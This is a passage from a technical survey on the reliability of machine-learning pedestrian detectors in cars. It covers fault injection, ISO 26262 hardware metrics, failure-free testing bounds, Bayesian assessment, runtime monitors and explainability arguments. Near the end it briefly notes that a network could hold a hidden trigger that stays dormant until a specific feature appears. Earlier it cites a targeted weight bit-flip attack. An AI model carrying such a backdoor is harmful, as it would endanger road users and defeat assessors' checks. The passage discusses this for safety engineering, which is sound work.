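where e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Nobody knows p beforehand, so engineers usually choose 0.5, which gives the largest n. When N is large, the formula reduces to

n ≈ t²p(1 − p) / e².

A margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025², or about 1,540 injections. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used 1,550 per layer and 155,000 in total. Once the number of possible faults is large, it hardly affects how many injections are needed, but halving the margin requires four times as many. A margin of one point at 99% confidence (t = 2.576) requires about 16,600.

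A margin of error of a few percentage points is too wide for measuring rare failures. In *Special Session*, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) ran 100 images with each injected fault, 38,500 runs in all, and planned for a margin of five points. Faults changed the answer in only about 2.5% of runs in one network and 2.3% in the other, so the planned margin was about twice the measured rate. Recalculating the margin with a rate of 2.5% and 385 faults gives about 1.6 points. If one fault in a thousand is harmful, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 injections.

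The formula also accounts only for the sampling of faults. It doesn't correct for an unrealistic fault model or an unrepresentative choice of images, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used only ten images. Random sampling also doesn't reveal the worst case. The same researchers cite an attack that made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 chosen weight bits out of 93 million, a combination that random injection would almost certainly never hit.

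### The same register in three networks

Jonckers and colleagues used register simulation to follow faults through the 8-bit systolic array described in the first section. Each column of the array has an accumulator below it, a 32-bit register that adds up partial results when a matrix is too big for the grid. The hardware then rounds the total, applies the layer's simple function using a lookup table and, in some layers, performs pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

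The researchers ran the network on each test image once without a fault, then many more times, each time flipping one random register bit at a random clock cycle. They compared each of these outputs with the fault-free one. A flip could have no effect, change the output numbers without changing the chosen class, or change the class.

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator flips that changed the class (worst case) |
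|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet adapted for colour images | Small colour photographs | 70.8% | About 30% |

The team sorted the registers into four groups. Faults had little effect on the chosen class when they occurred in the grid's 8-bit registers, which hold weights and inputs, or in the registers after the accumulator, which handle rounding, the lookup table and pooling. The 32-bit registers that pass partial sums down the grid were much more sensitive, and the accumulators were the most sensitive.

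Jonckers and colleagues attribute this pattern to the range of values a register can hold and how long it holds them. A flip in a high bit of a 32-bit sum can change it by more than a billion. An accumulator also holds its sum for many clock cycles while more results arrive, so a particle has more time to hit it. Pooling registers hold values for a long time too, and with the smallest grid, nearly 18% of flips in them changed LeNet's output numbers on the digit task. But these registers have only 8 bits, and the flips hardly ever changed the chosen class.

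The differences between networks are harder to explain. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the drop from 25% to 2.5% to greater redundancy in LeNet, and the rise to 30% to the lower accuracy of the photograph network. A less accurate network tends to have a smaller gap between its two highest-scoring classes, so a smaller error can reverse their order. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the images and the input layer changed too. Accuracy also can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network was almost as accurate as LeNet on the same digits but about ten times as sensitive.

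A neural network's tolerance of hardware faults depends on the particular combination of network, task, number format and circuit, so engineers have to measure it again when any of these changes. Most bit flips in the 8-bit registers did no harm, but a flip in the same register was twelve times as likely to change the answer in one network as in another. These results only partly support the presumption, noted by Kundu and colleagues in 2021, that neural networks are inherently tolerant of faults. The three networks are also tiny classifiers, so none of the percentages should be used in a safety case for a pedestrian detector.

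### What ISO 26262 asks of the hardware

The hardware part of ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) published in its current edition, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures.

The targets depend on distinctions between faults, which In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) illustrates with power steering. If the chip that drives the steering motor fails, the wheel could turn unexpectedly. Without a safety mechanism, this would be a single-point fault, because it leads directly to the hazard. In the example, the failure rate is 28 FIT, and an added current check catches 90% of cases, leaving 2.8 FIT of residual faults. The check relies on a relay to cut the power. A relay that has already failed unnoticed is a latent fault, which does no harm until the motor driver also fails.

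If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, the two architectural metrics are

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual rate) / λ

latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (λ − single-point − residual rate).

A third target limits how often random hardware failures violate a safety goal. The 2018 edition expresses it as an average probability per hour over the operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018). Developers may instead assess each cause of a violation separately.

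| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% (recommended) | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% (recommended) | At least 80% (recommended) | At least 90% |
| Failure rate | Below 100 FIT (recommended) | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

Secondary tables often omit some of this information. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* and Texas Instruments (2020) give the same percentages as the standard but don't show which values are only recommendations. The standard marks these by putting the level in brackets. Texas Instruments writes "at most" 10 or 100 FIT where Infineon has "below". Levels B and C share one failure-rate target, which can look like a misprint. Tables from before 2018 need particular care because the current edition updated the targets for the architectural metrics. ISO now lists that edition for revision.

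### Working out the protection a chip needs

Suppose an accelerator has 200 FIT of raw upsets. This is an assumed figure, but at 20.49 FIT per megabit it corresponds to about ten megabits of unprotected memory. Suppose also that 30% of upsets change the detector's answer, the worst share that Jonckers and colleagues found. The harmful rate is then 200 × 0.30 = 60 FIT. To stay within a budget of 10 FIT, protections must catch at least 1 − 10/60, or 83%, of the harmful faults. In general,

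c ≥ 1 − B / (λP),

where c is the share caught, B is the budget, λ is the raw rate and P is the share of upsets that do harm.

The 30% is deliberately pessimistic because it is the figure for the most sensitive register, applied to every bit. At 2.5%, the harmful rate would be 5 FIT, and the accelerator would meet the budget without any protection.

Allowing the accelerator 10 FIT is generous, however, because level D requires all the hardware that could violate the safety goal to stay below 10 FIT in total. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives an example in which a control unit alone uses 3 FIT. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) divides a 10 FIT chip budget by area, which leaves this small accelerator between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT, depending on its configuration. With 0.27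 FIT, the protections in the earlier example would have to catch 99.55% of harmful faults, although an accelerator that small would also have fewer upsets.

Meeting the failure-rate target doesn't guarantee meeting the single-point fault metric. If the 200 FIT were the only failures counted, a remaining 10 FIT would give a metric of 1 − 10/200 = 95%, short of the 99% required for level D. Reaching 99% would allow only 2 FIT to remain, so the protections would have to catch about 97% of harmful faults.

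### When a wrong answer is not a hazard

This calculation is too strict because it counts every changed answer as dangerous. If a bit flip makes the network label a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car should still brake. Rech counts an error as critical only if an object disappears or a false one appears. An error is tolerable if the detection is still good enough, for example when the box around a person shifts slightly. SMIRK's radar check would also keep most false pedestrians from triggering the brake.

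The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. A flipped bit in an accumulator corrupts the result for only one image, whereas one in a stored weight can corrupt the results for every image until the chip reloads the weight. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* reports that, for one robot accelerator, reloading data after every 3,600 collision checks adds no more than 1% to power use. A braking system that handles ten images a second would take six minutes to process 3,600 images, so it would have to reload its weights much more often.

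The experiments also count an answer as wrong if it differs from the answer in the fault-free run. Jonckers and colleagues' photograph network gave the wrong answer for 29% of images even without a fault, so some bit flips that changed its answer may have corrected it.

A fault that hangs the accelerator can also be hazardous, because the detector then produces no output. The Ethos-U55 analysis leaves crashes out of its calculation, which is reasonable only if something else in the car detects them and restarts the chip in time.

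### Wrong results without an alarm

In silent data corruption, a chip delivers a wrong result on time and without an alarm, so a simple timer that detects unresponsive chips will miss it. The evidence on how common this is comes mainly from data centres. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found about one machine in a thousand affected. That figure is a poor guide to the rate in cars, whose chips have different designs and workloads, but it shows that ordinary factory testing lets some faulty chips through.

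Angione and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from Meta and Intel, calculate that a test covering 99% of possible faults still leaves about ten million untested in a chip with a billion gates. They also simulated tests of a floating-point unit, a circuit that does arithmetic on numbers such as 32-bit weights. After two kinds of test, 430 of 71,692 possible stuck-at faults and 2,658 of 67,969 delay faults remained undetected. Delay faults are especially troublesome because they may appear only at a certain temperature, voltage and workload.

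Such faults can harm a detector before it reaches a car. During training, thousands of chips exchange their results, so one faulty chip can corrupt the whole run. The run soon fails visibly if the chip produces "not a number", but Angione and colleagues warn that if it produces plausible wrong values, training can seem to make progress for weeks. A car's hardware checks wouldn't detect the resulting bad weights, because the chip in the car would be processing them correctly.

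### Codes, checksums and second opinions

An error-correcting code stores extra bits with the data so that the memory can find and restore a flipped bit. Rech tested this protection by putting GPUs in a neutron beam with the code switched on and off, while they ran a detector from the YOLO family, to which SMIRK's also belongs. The code cut silent errors by a factor of about ten. The vast majority of silent errors were tolerable without the code, but most of those that remained with it changed the detection. The code had removed mainly harmless memory errors and left the errors from the chip's logic, so the number of dangerous errors fell by much less than a factor of ten. The GPUs dated from 2022 or earlier, and Angione and colleagues add that flips of several bits at once, which can defeat the usual codes, are more common in newer chips.

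A checksum can detect errors in the arithmetic. In the four-cell array, the top row holds the weights 2 and −4, and the bottom row holds 4 and 5. An extra column holds the sum of each row, −2 and 9, and computes 3 × (−2) + 2 × 9 = 12 from the same inputs. The two ordinary columns output 14 and −2, which also add up to 12. If a fault changes the 14 to 12, their sum drops to 10 and no longer matches the extra column. A checksum can miss a damaged weight if the chip calculates the extra column's weights after the damage, because both totals then contain the same error and still match.

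Duplication means doing the calculation twice and comparing the results. It can catch many kinds of fault, but takes twice the hardware or twice the time. Repeating the work on the same circuit also won't reveal a stuck bit that spoils both runs in the same way. Rech considers full duplication a poor fit for neural networks, because most of the faults it catches are harmless. Safe-NEureka offers redundancy as a mode of operation, so the satellite doesn't have to pay for it all the time. (A third copy allows a majority vote, and a later section deals with ways to triplicate only the important parts.)

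Some lower-overhead protections look for results that a fault-free network would almost never produce. Angione and colleagues recorded the largest output of a network's first layer over 10,000 fault-free images. In operation, the system reruns the calculation if an output exceeds that maximum, and raises a critical warning if the problem persists. In two image classifiers, simple checks like this caught about 96% of the faults that would have changed the answer and stopped fewer than 0.43% of the harmless runs.

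In the 200 FIT example, catching 96% would leave 2.4 FIT, which is within the 10 FIT budget but slightly above the 2 FIT that the single-point fault metric allows. But the classifiers used 32-bit floating-point weights, in which a dangerous bit flip often produces an enormous number. Harmful values in an 8-bit network stand out less, so the same check would probably catch fewer of them.

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a second, much smaller network that checks the main network's output scores for unusual patterns. The second network increases the parameter count by about 1% or less and requires no change to the main network. Across five image classifiers, it caught between 91% and 95% of the misclassifications caused by flipped parameters.

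The method also raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers. Half of the test cases contained a harmful fault, whereas in a car almost none would. At ten images a second, even the lowest rate would mean a false alarm about every four seconds, while a real fault might not occur in the car's lifetime. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters and repeating the calculation after an alarm. A braking system couldn't shut down every few seconds, so it could use the method only if it had time to reload and recalculate that often.

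## Measuring how often a learned function fails

Engineers can calculate a chip's failure rate from the rates of particle strikes and defects. They have no comparable method for a learned function such as a pedestrian detector, so they estimate its failure rate mainly by testing. They usually report its accuracy on a set of test images, which is useful for comparing networks but doesn't measure reliability.

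### What a test score leaves out

Reliability depends on how people use a system. Engineers describe that use with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that test accuracy estimates reliability only if the test images represent this profile. Test images often don't, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the network learns every category well. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images is good for exposing weaknesses, but it gives the wrong average accuracy for a car driven mostly by day.

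Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, whereas the opposite mistake mostly just holds up traffic. For the brake, missing a pedestrian 10 metres ahead matters far more than missing one at 80 metres.

Counting successive camera images as independent tests can also make a detector seem more reliable than the evidence supports. Suppose a test video shows 20 pedestrians for 100 images each, and the detector finds them in every image. If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably plausible given the result. If the 2,000 images count as 2,000 tests, that limit is 0.15%. But a pedestrian's clothes and the lighting barely change from one image to the next, so the video is closer to 20 tests, for which the limit is 14%.

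### The bound from failure-free testing

The same reasoning works for hours of driving. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, a system gets through T hours without one with probability exp(−λT). A failure-free test gives 95% confidence that the rate is below λ if a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

For 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the hardware limit at the strictest level of ISO 26262, this means 3 × 10⁸ hours, which would take one car about 34,000 years of driving day and night. If the car fails once in that time, the required total rises to about 4.7/λ, or 54,000 years.

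The target is not unreasonably strict. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours annually, so even at 10⁻⁸ failures an hour they would have about three failures a year in total.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian inference, which starts from an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with test results. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the probability that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

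t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only a 1% chance of another 100,000.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. For one program, they extrapolated from experimental data that 23 faults would have to be removed, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

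Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a bad fix can make a program much worse. This seems especially relevant to a learned detector, because the usual fix is retraining, which can change millions of weights at once. The new network might detect people wearing reflective strips but miss more children than the old one did.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish failures per hour from the probability of failure on demand, which suits systems that rarely have to act, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. An emergency brake needs both measures. Needless braking can happen at any moment, so it is measured per hour. Missing a pedestrian is dangerous only when the pedestrian is in the car's path, so dangerous misses can be measured per encounter, and encounters can be staged. If a pedestrian is in the path once in 1,000 hours (an invented figure), 10⁻⁸ dangerous misses an hour corresponds to 10⁻⁵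 per encounter. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free encounters, or almost three years on a test track that stages one every five minutes. This is expensive but possible, provided that the staged encounters resemble those on the road.

### What driverless fleets and simulators add

A fleet accumulates hours much faster than one car. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is about 18 million hours at an assumed average of 15 mph. Even with no failures, those hours would support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸ would take about 4.5 billion miles.

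The same mileage is enough to make a comparison with human drivers, who crash far more often than 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. It also reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the benchmark rate. The serious-injury rate is based on only about three crashes, but the 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, or 0.03 per million miles. That is still a seventh of the benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

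An independent analysis by IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, though by a smaller margin and for a broader class of crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

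The operational profile limits what these figures show. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are at risk. The figures describe whole vehicles with several kinds of sensor, so they can't be used to work out a camera detector's miss rate.

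Simulators can supply far more hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles but driven only about 20 million on roads. At 15 mph, ten billion miles takes about 670 million hours, enough in theory to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. SMIRK's simulator contains eight pedestrian figures, and a billion more miles with the same eight would provide hardly any evidence about a road worker wearing reflective strips. Simulation is probably more useful for producing rare situations on purpose, as long as engineers know how often those situations occur on real roads.

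### Daylight, night and rain at night

Partition-based assessment makes the operational profile explicit. Engineers divide use into situations and estimate how often each occurs and how often the system fails in it. The overall failure probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where w is a situation's share of use and p is the failure probability within it. Suppose the brake's encounters with pedestrians fall into three groups:

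| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Contribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.80 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% |
| Dry night | 0.18 | 10⁻⁴ | 18 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2% |
| Rain at night | 0.02 | 10⁻² | 200 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.4% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

Rainy nights are the rarest situation but account for over 90% of the failures. A test set with equal numbers of encounters from each group would give an average failure rate of 3.4 × 10⁻³, about fifteen times too high. A test set without rainy nights would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about eleven times too low. Eliminating all daylight failures would hardly change the overall rate, but making failures on rainy nights ten times rarer would cut it to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

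The table also shows where testing is practical. About 300 failure-free encounters are enough to show that the failure probability on rainy nights is below 10⁻². Random driving would need some 15,000 encounters to include 300 on rainy nights, but a test track can stage them. Showing that the daylight failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million encounters, no matter how engineers divide up the roads.

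Zhao and colleagues apply the same sum to much smaller pieces of the space of possible inputs. They divide it into cells, each small enough that all inputs in it should have the same correct answer. They estimate how likely an input is to fall into each cell, then feed the network random inputs from that cell and count the wrong answers. This tests inputs near each known image as well as the image itself.

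The estimated failure probability was lower than the test error in one case and higher in another. In a toy task with points in a square, the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but its estimated failure probability was 0.49%. A classifier of small colour photographs had a test error of 8.5% and an estimated failure probability of 23.4%. Slight changes to a photograph often changed this network's answer, which ordinary testing doesn't reveal.

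These were small research networks from 2021, and the method becomes much harder to apply to real camera images. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the team compressed the photographs and examined only the 23,000 most probable cells. The method also assumes that the available data represent the operational profile and the network does better than guessing in every cell. If a cell contains no labelled data, the method counts the network's majority answer as correct. A region where the detector is nearly always wrong would therefore look safe, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such regions would need another method.

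Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) connect these estimates to the safety of the whole system in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They identify the system's hazards, set a tolerable risk by comparison with human performance or a system without AI, and use a fault tree to divide that risk among the components. This gives the ML component a justified numerical limit, whereas SMIRK's 7% limit on misses had no such justification.

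### Using evidence from before the road test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so they add assumptions to fill the gaps. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

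Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, an engineering goal much stricter than the required rate λ. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a failure-free test, that prior puts all the remaining doubt just above λ. A system there fails the requirement but has the best chance of surviving the test anyway. After T failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than λ is then at least

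θ exp(−εT) / (θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−λT)).

The table gives the testing needed for 95% confidence when ε is a hundredth of λ:

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free hours needed | One car's driving for λ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2/λ | 59,000 years |
| 50% | 3.0/λ | 34,000 years |
| 90% | 0.75/λ | 8,600 years |
| 95% | None | None |

With 50% prior confidence, the method happens to need about as much testing as the classical bound, and a more sceptical assessor needs more. With 90%, the method cuts the required driving by three quarters. For the US fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares 69 million miles without a death under this method with 275 million under the classical bound. With 95%, the assessor already believes the conclusion, so the test adds nothing essential.

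The weak point is therefore the justification for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car safely, perhaps without any machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. Explanations of the network might also help justify θ. Littlewood and Strigini doubted arguments based on a good development process. If a process has succeeded in all n past projects, an assessor with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and only if the new project resembles the old ones. It is also hard to establish that those ten projects succeeded, because testing can't confirm such low failure rates.

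Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a seemingly harmless prior can greatly affect how much testing a reliability claim needs. In one example, an assessor wants 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor commits to only part of that prior, the conservative method requires 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With weaker prior beliefs, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

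These calculations assume that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can drop this assumption. Without it, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when other evidence is weak, a growing number of failure-free runs can eventually lower conservative confidence. This is because a long record without failures could also come from a system that is slightly too unreliable, if its test runs were so alike that they tended to succeed together.

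### Two channels in the same rain

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and either can trigger the brake. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Testing each channel to 10⁻⁴ takes only about 30,000 failure-free encounters, so adding the second channel seems to make it practical to support a 10⁻⁸ claim that would otherwise take too much testing.

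A common-cause failure disables both channels at once. The cause could be a shared power supply, a gap in training data that both channels use, or spray that hides a pedestrian from both sensors. If a fraction β of each channel's failures has a common cause, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5%, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The second channel makes the brake about 20 times less likely to fail than it would be with one channel, but the brake is still about 500 times more likely to fail than if the channels failed independently. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common causes, so removing some of them would help most.

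Channels can also fail together even if they share no parts or training data because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others for any design. Suppose two channels both have the failure probabilities in the table for daylight, dry nights and rainy nights, and fail independently within each situation. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities gives a 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ probability that both fail. The correct calculation squares the probability within each situation before averaging, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, about forty times more. If one channel has failed, it is probably raining at night, so the other is much more likely to fail too.

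Experiments with conventional software support this. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Testing also cannot easily prove that very reliable channels are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would claim a joint rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider it clear that using separately designed versions improves reliability somewhat over using a single one. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018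 and found none that studied defences against common-cause failure for neural networks.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail independently than two networks that read the same camera image, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor indispensable and cameras alone insufficient. A safety case still needs a measurement of how much the channels' failures overlap, which engineers can get only from encounters in which at least one channel fails.

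### Changed conditions and unfamiliar inputs

A reliability figure can become outdated even if the car hasn't changed. Suppose the owner moves to a wetter city, where 75% of encounters happen in daylight, 15% on dry nights and 10% on rainy nights. The brake's overall failure probability rises from 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻³. Engineers can calculate this without new tests if the failure probability in each situation stays the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest detecting such shifts by continuously estimating the profile from data that systems collect in operation. This doesn't require anyone to label the images.

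A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and triggers a safer response when it detects a possible problem. The simplest kind checks the surrounding conditions. For example, a rain sensor and a light sensor can recognise a rainy night without machine learning. If they do so in 90% of such encounters, and the car then drives slowly enough that a brake failure causes no harm, the original total of 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ falls to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Making the network ten times better in the rain would achieve the same reduction, but a rain sensor is much easier to verify.

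Such a monitor detects only conditions that its designers thought of. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch the rest by comparing each input with what the system has learned is normal. Ranjbar and colleagues sort these methods for vehicle perception into three groups. Reconstruction-based methods compress and rebuild the input, then measure how far the result differs from the original. Prediction-based methods compare the input with what the system predicted would come next. Confidence-based methods use the network's own uncertainty.

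SMIRK's reconstruction-based filter removed most false detections but also some real pedestrians. It can only discard detections, so it can't recover pedestrians the detector missed.

Ranjbar and colleagues also describe INDRA, a reconstruction-based monitor from 2020 that checks the messages between a vehicle's control units for attacks. For many kinds of attack, it detected more than 80% of cases, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. These messages are far more regular than street scenes, so it would probably be hard to match this performance with a camera monitor.

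Even a better camera monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the detector fails in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters. There would be about 100 false alarms for each real failure. Full braking at every alarm would create a new hazard, so the response has to be mild, such as slowing down gently.

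The 90% also has to be measured on the detector's actual failures. Developers often test a monitor on obviously strange images, such as scenes from a different kind of road, which may be much easier to recognise than a pedestrian in reflective strips on an otherwise ordinary street. If the monitor and the detector learned from the same images, they may fail on the same cases, and the calculation for common causes applies to them too.

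## The argument that explainability makes systems more dependable

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour by testing alone would take one car about 34,000 years of failure-free driving. Many engineers hope that explanations of the network can supply some of the missing evidence. Spelled out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Testing alone cannot show that a learned component meets the required failure rate.
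2. An explanation shows why the model gives its outputs.
3. The explanation is faithful, so it reflects what the model actually computes.
4. An assessor can judge from it whether the model's reasons will hold across the operating conditions.
5. That judgement justifies more confidence than the test results do by themselves.

Suppose heat maps suggest that a pedestrian detector responds to heads and legs. An assessor might reason that nearly every pedestrian has a visible head or legs, and so expect the detector to work on streets where it has not been tested. If the maps suggested that it responds to the shadows at people's feet instead, the assessor would expect it to fail in cloudy weather.

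Engineers seldom state all five premises, but "Explainability First!", a contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, comes close. It argues that safety engineers need hard evidence for a safety case, so "Explainability first!" is a better motto than "Safety first!" for systems based on machine learning, at least from the viewpoint of external assessors. Speith and colleagues argue similarly for explaining chips. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) counts explanations among the contributions to a safety case, and the European project SAFEXPLAIN builds on the same idea. Ranjbar and colleagues list a lack of explainability among the obstacles to using machine learning for reliability assurance in cars. *Explainable AI* (2026) goes further by proposing explainability as "a pathway to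 formal certification and auditing".

### When test results are enough

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanations from AI systems in much of medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials support it, although its mechanism remains unclear. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. London concludes that verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results when causal knowledge is this incomplete.

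For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in AI certification and explanation methods. One group expected explanations to have little influence on certification, partly because regulators can set performance thresholds instead. One expert suggested that certifiers might have to ask only whether using the AI would reduce traffic injuries and deaths.

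London's argument works where tests can show that a system meets the required failure rate. A trial with a few thousand patients can establish an error rate of one in a hundred. Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to be compared with human drivers, but no fleet has driven far enough to establish a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the strictest limit ISO 26262 sets for hardware. The first premise is therefore probably false for a car that only has to injure fewer people than human drivers do, and true for one that has to meet the ISO limit. Test results also apply only to the software version and conditions tested.

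Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, give a mathematical reason for doubting test results. Applied to the brake, their proof runs as follows. One detector computes a score s(x) from an image x. A second computes

s(x) + W·v,

where v is 1 if the pedestrian wears reflective strips and 0 otherwise. If no test image contains strips, v is always 0 and the two detectors give identical scores. They have the same accuracy and the same miss rate, and no statistic calculated from those tests can tell them apart. On the road, a large negative W makes the second detector miss road workers. An engineer who can read the weights will see W without any image of a road worker.

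The proof shows that a model's structure can reveal defects that a given test set can't, but not that current explanation methods find them in a real detector. W is easy to spot here because it has a name and we already know it should be zero. Shakhovska and colleagues score explanations by comparing them with a reference profile of sensitivities, and nobody has a profile of correct sensitivities for a network with 7.5 million parameters. A neural network can also contain a trigger that stays inactive until the strips appear, so heat maps of ordinary images would look normal. Anyone who thinks of reflective strips can also add them to the test set.

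### Putting the assurance outside the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that testing is not enough. They think assurance requires knowing how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties it needs. Engineers can know this about traditional software but not about ML components. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat ML components as "untrusted black boxes" and check them from outside while the system runs, so that the safety case rests mainly on simpler parts that engineers understand. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI, and doubt that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy provide much credible assurance.

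This plan suits one of SMIRK's two hazards, braking on an empty road. A few lines of radar code can prevent it regardless of the network's output, and an assessor can check those lines. The other hazard, missing a pedestrian, is harder to guard against because the guard must detect pedestrians itself. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such a guard may also need machine learning, of a different kind from the main system's. The safety case then needs evidence that the two learned components rarely fail together, which is hard to get if both perform poorly on rainy nights.

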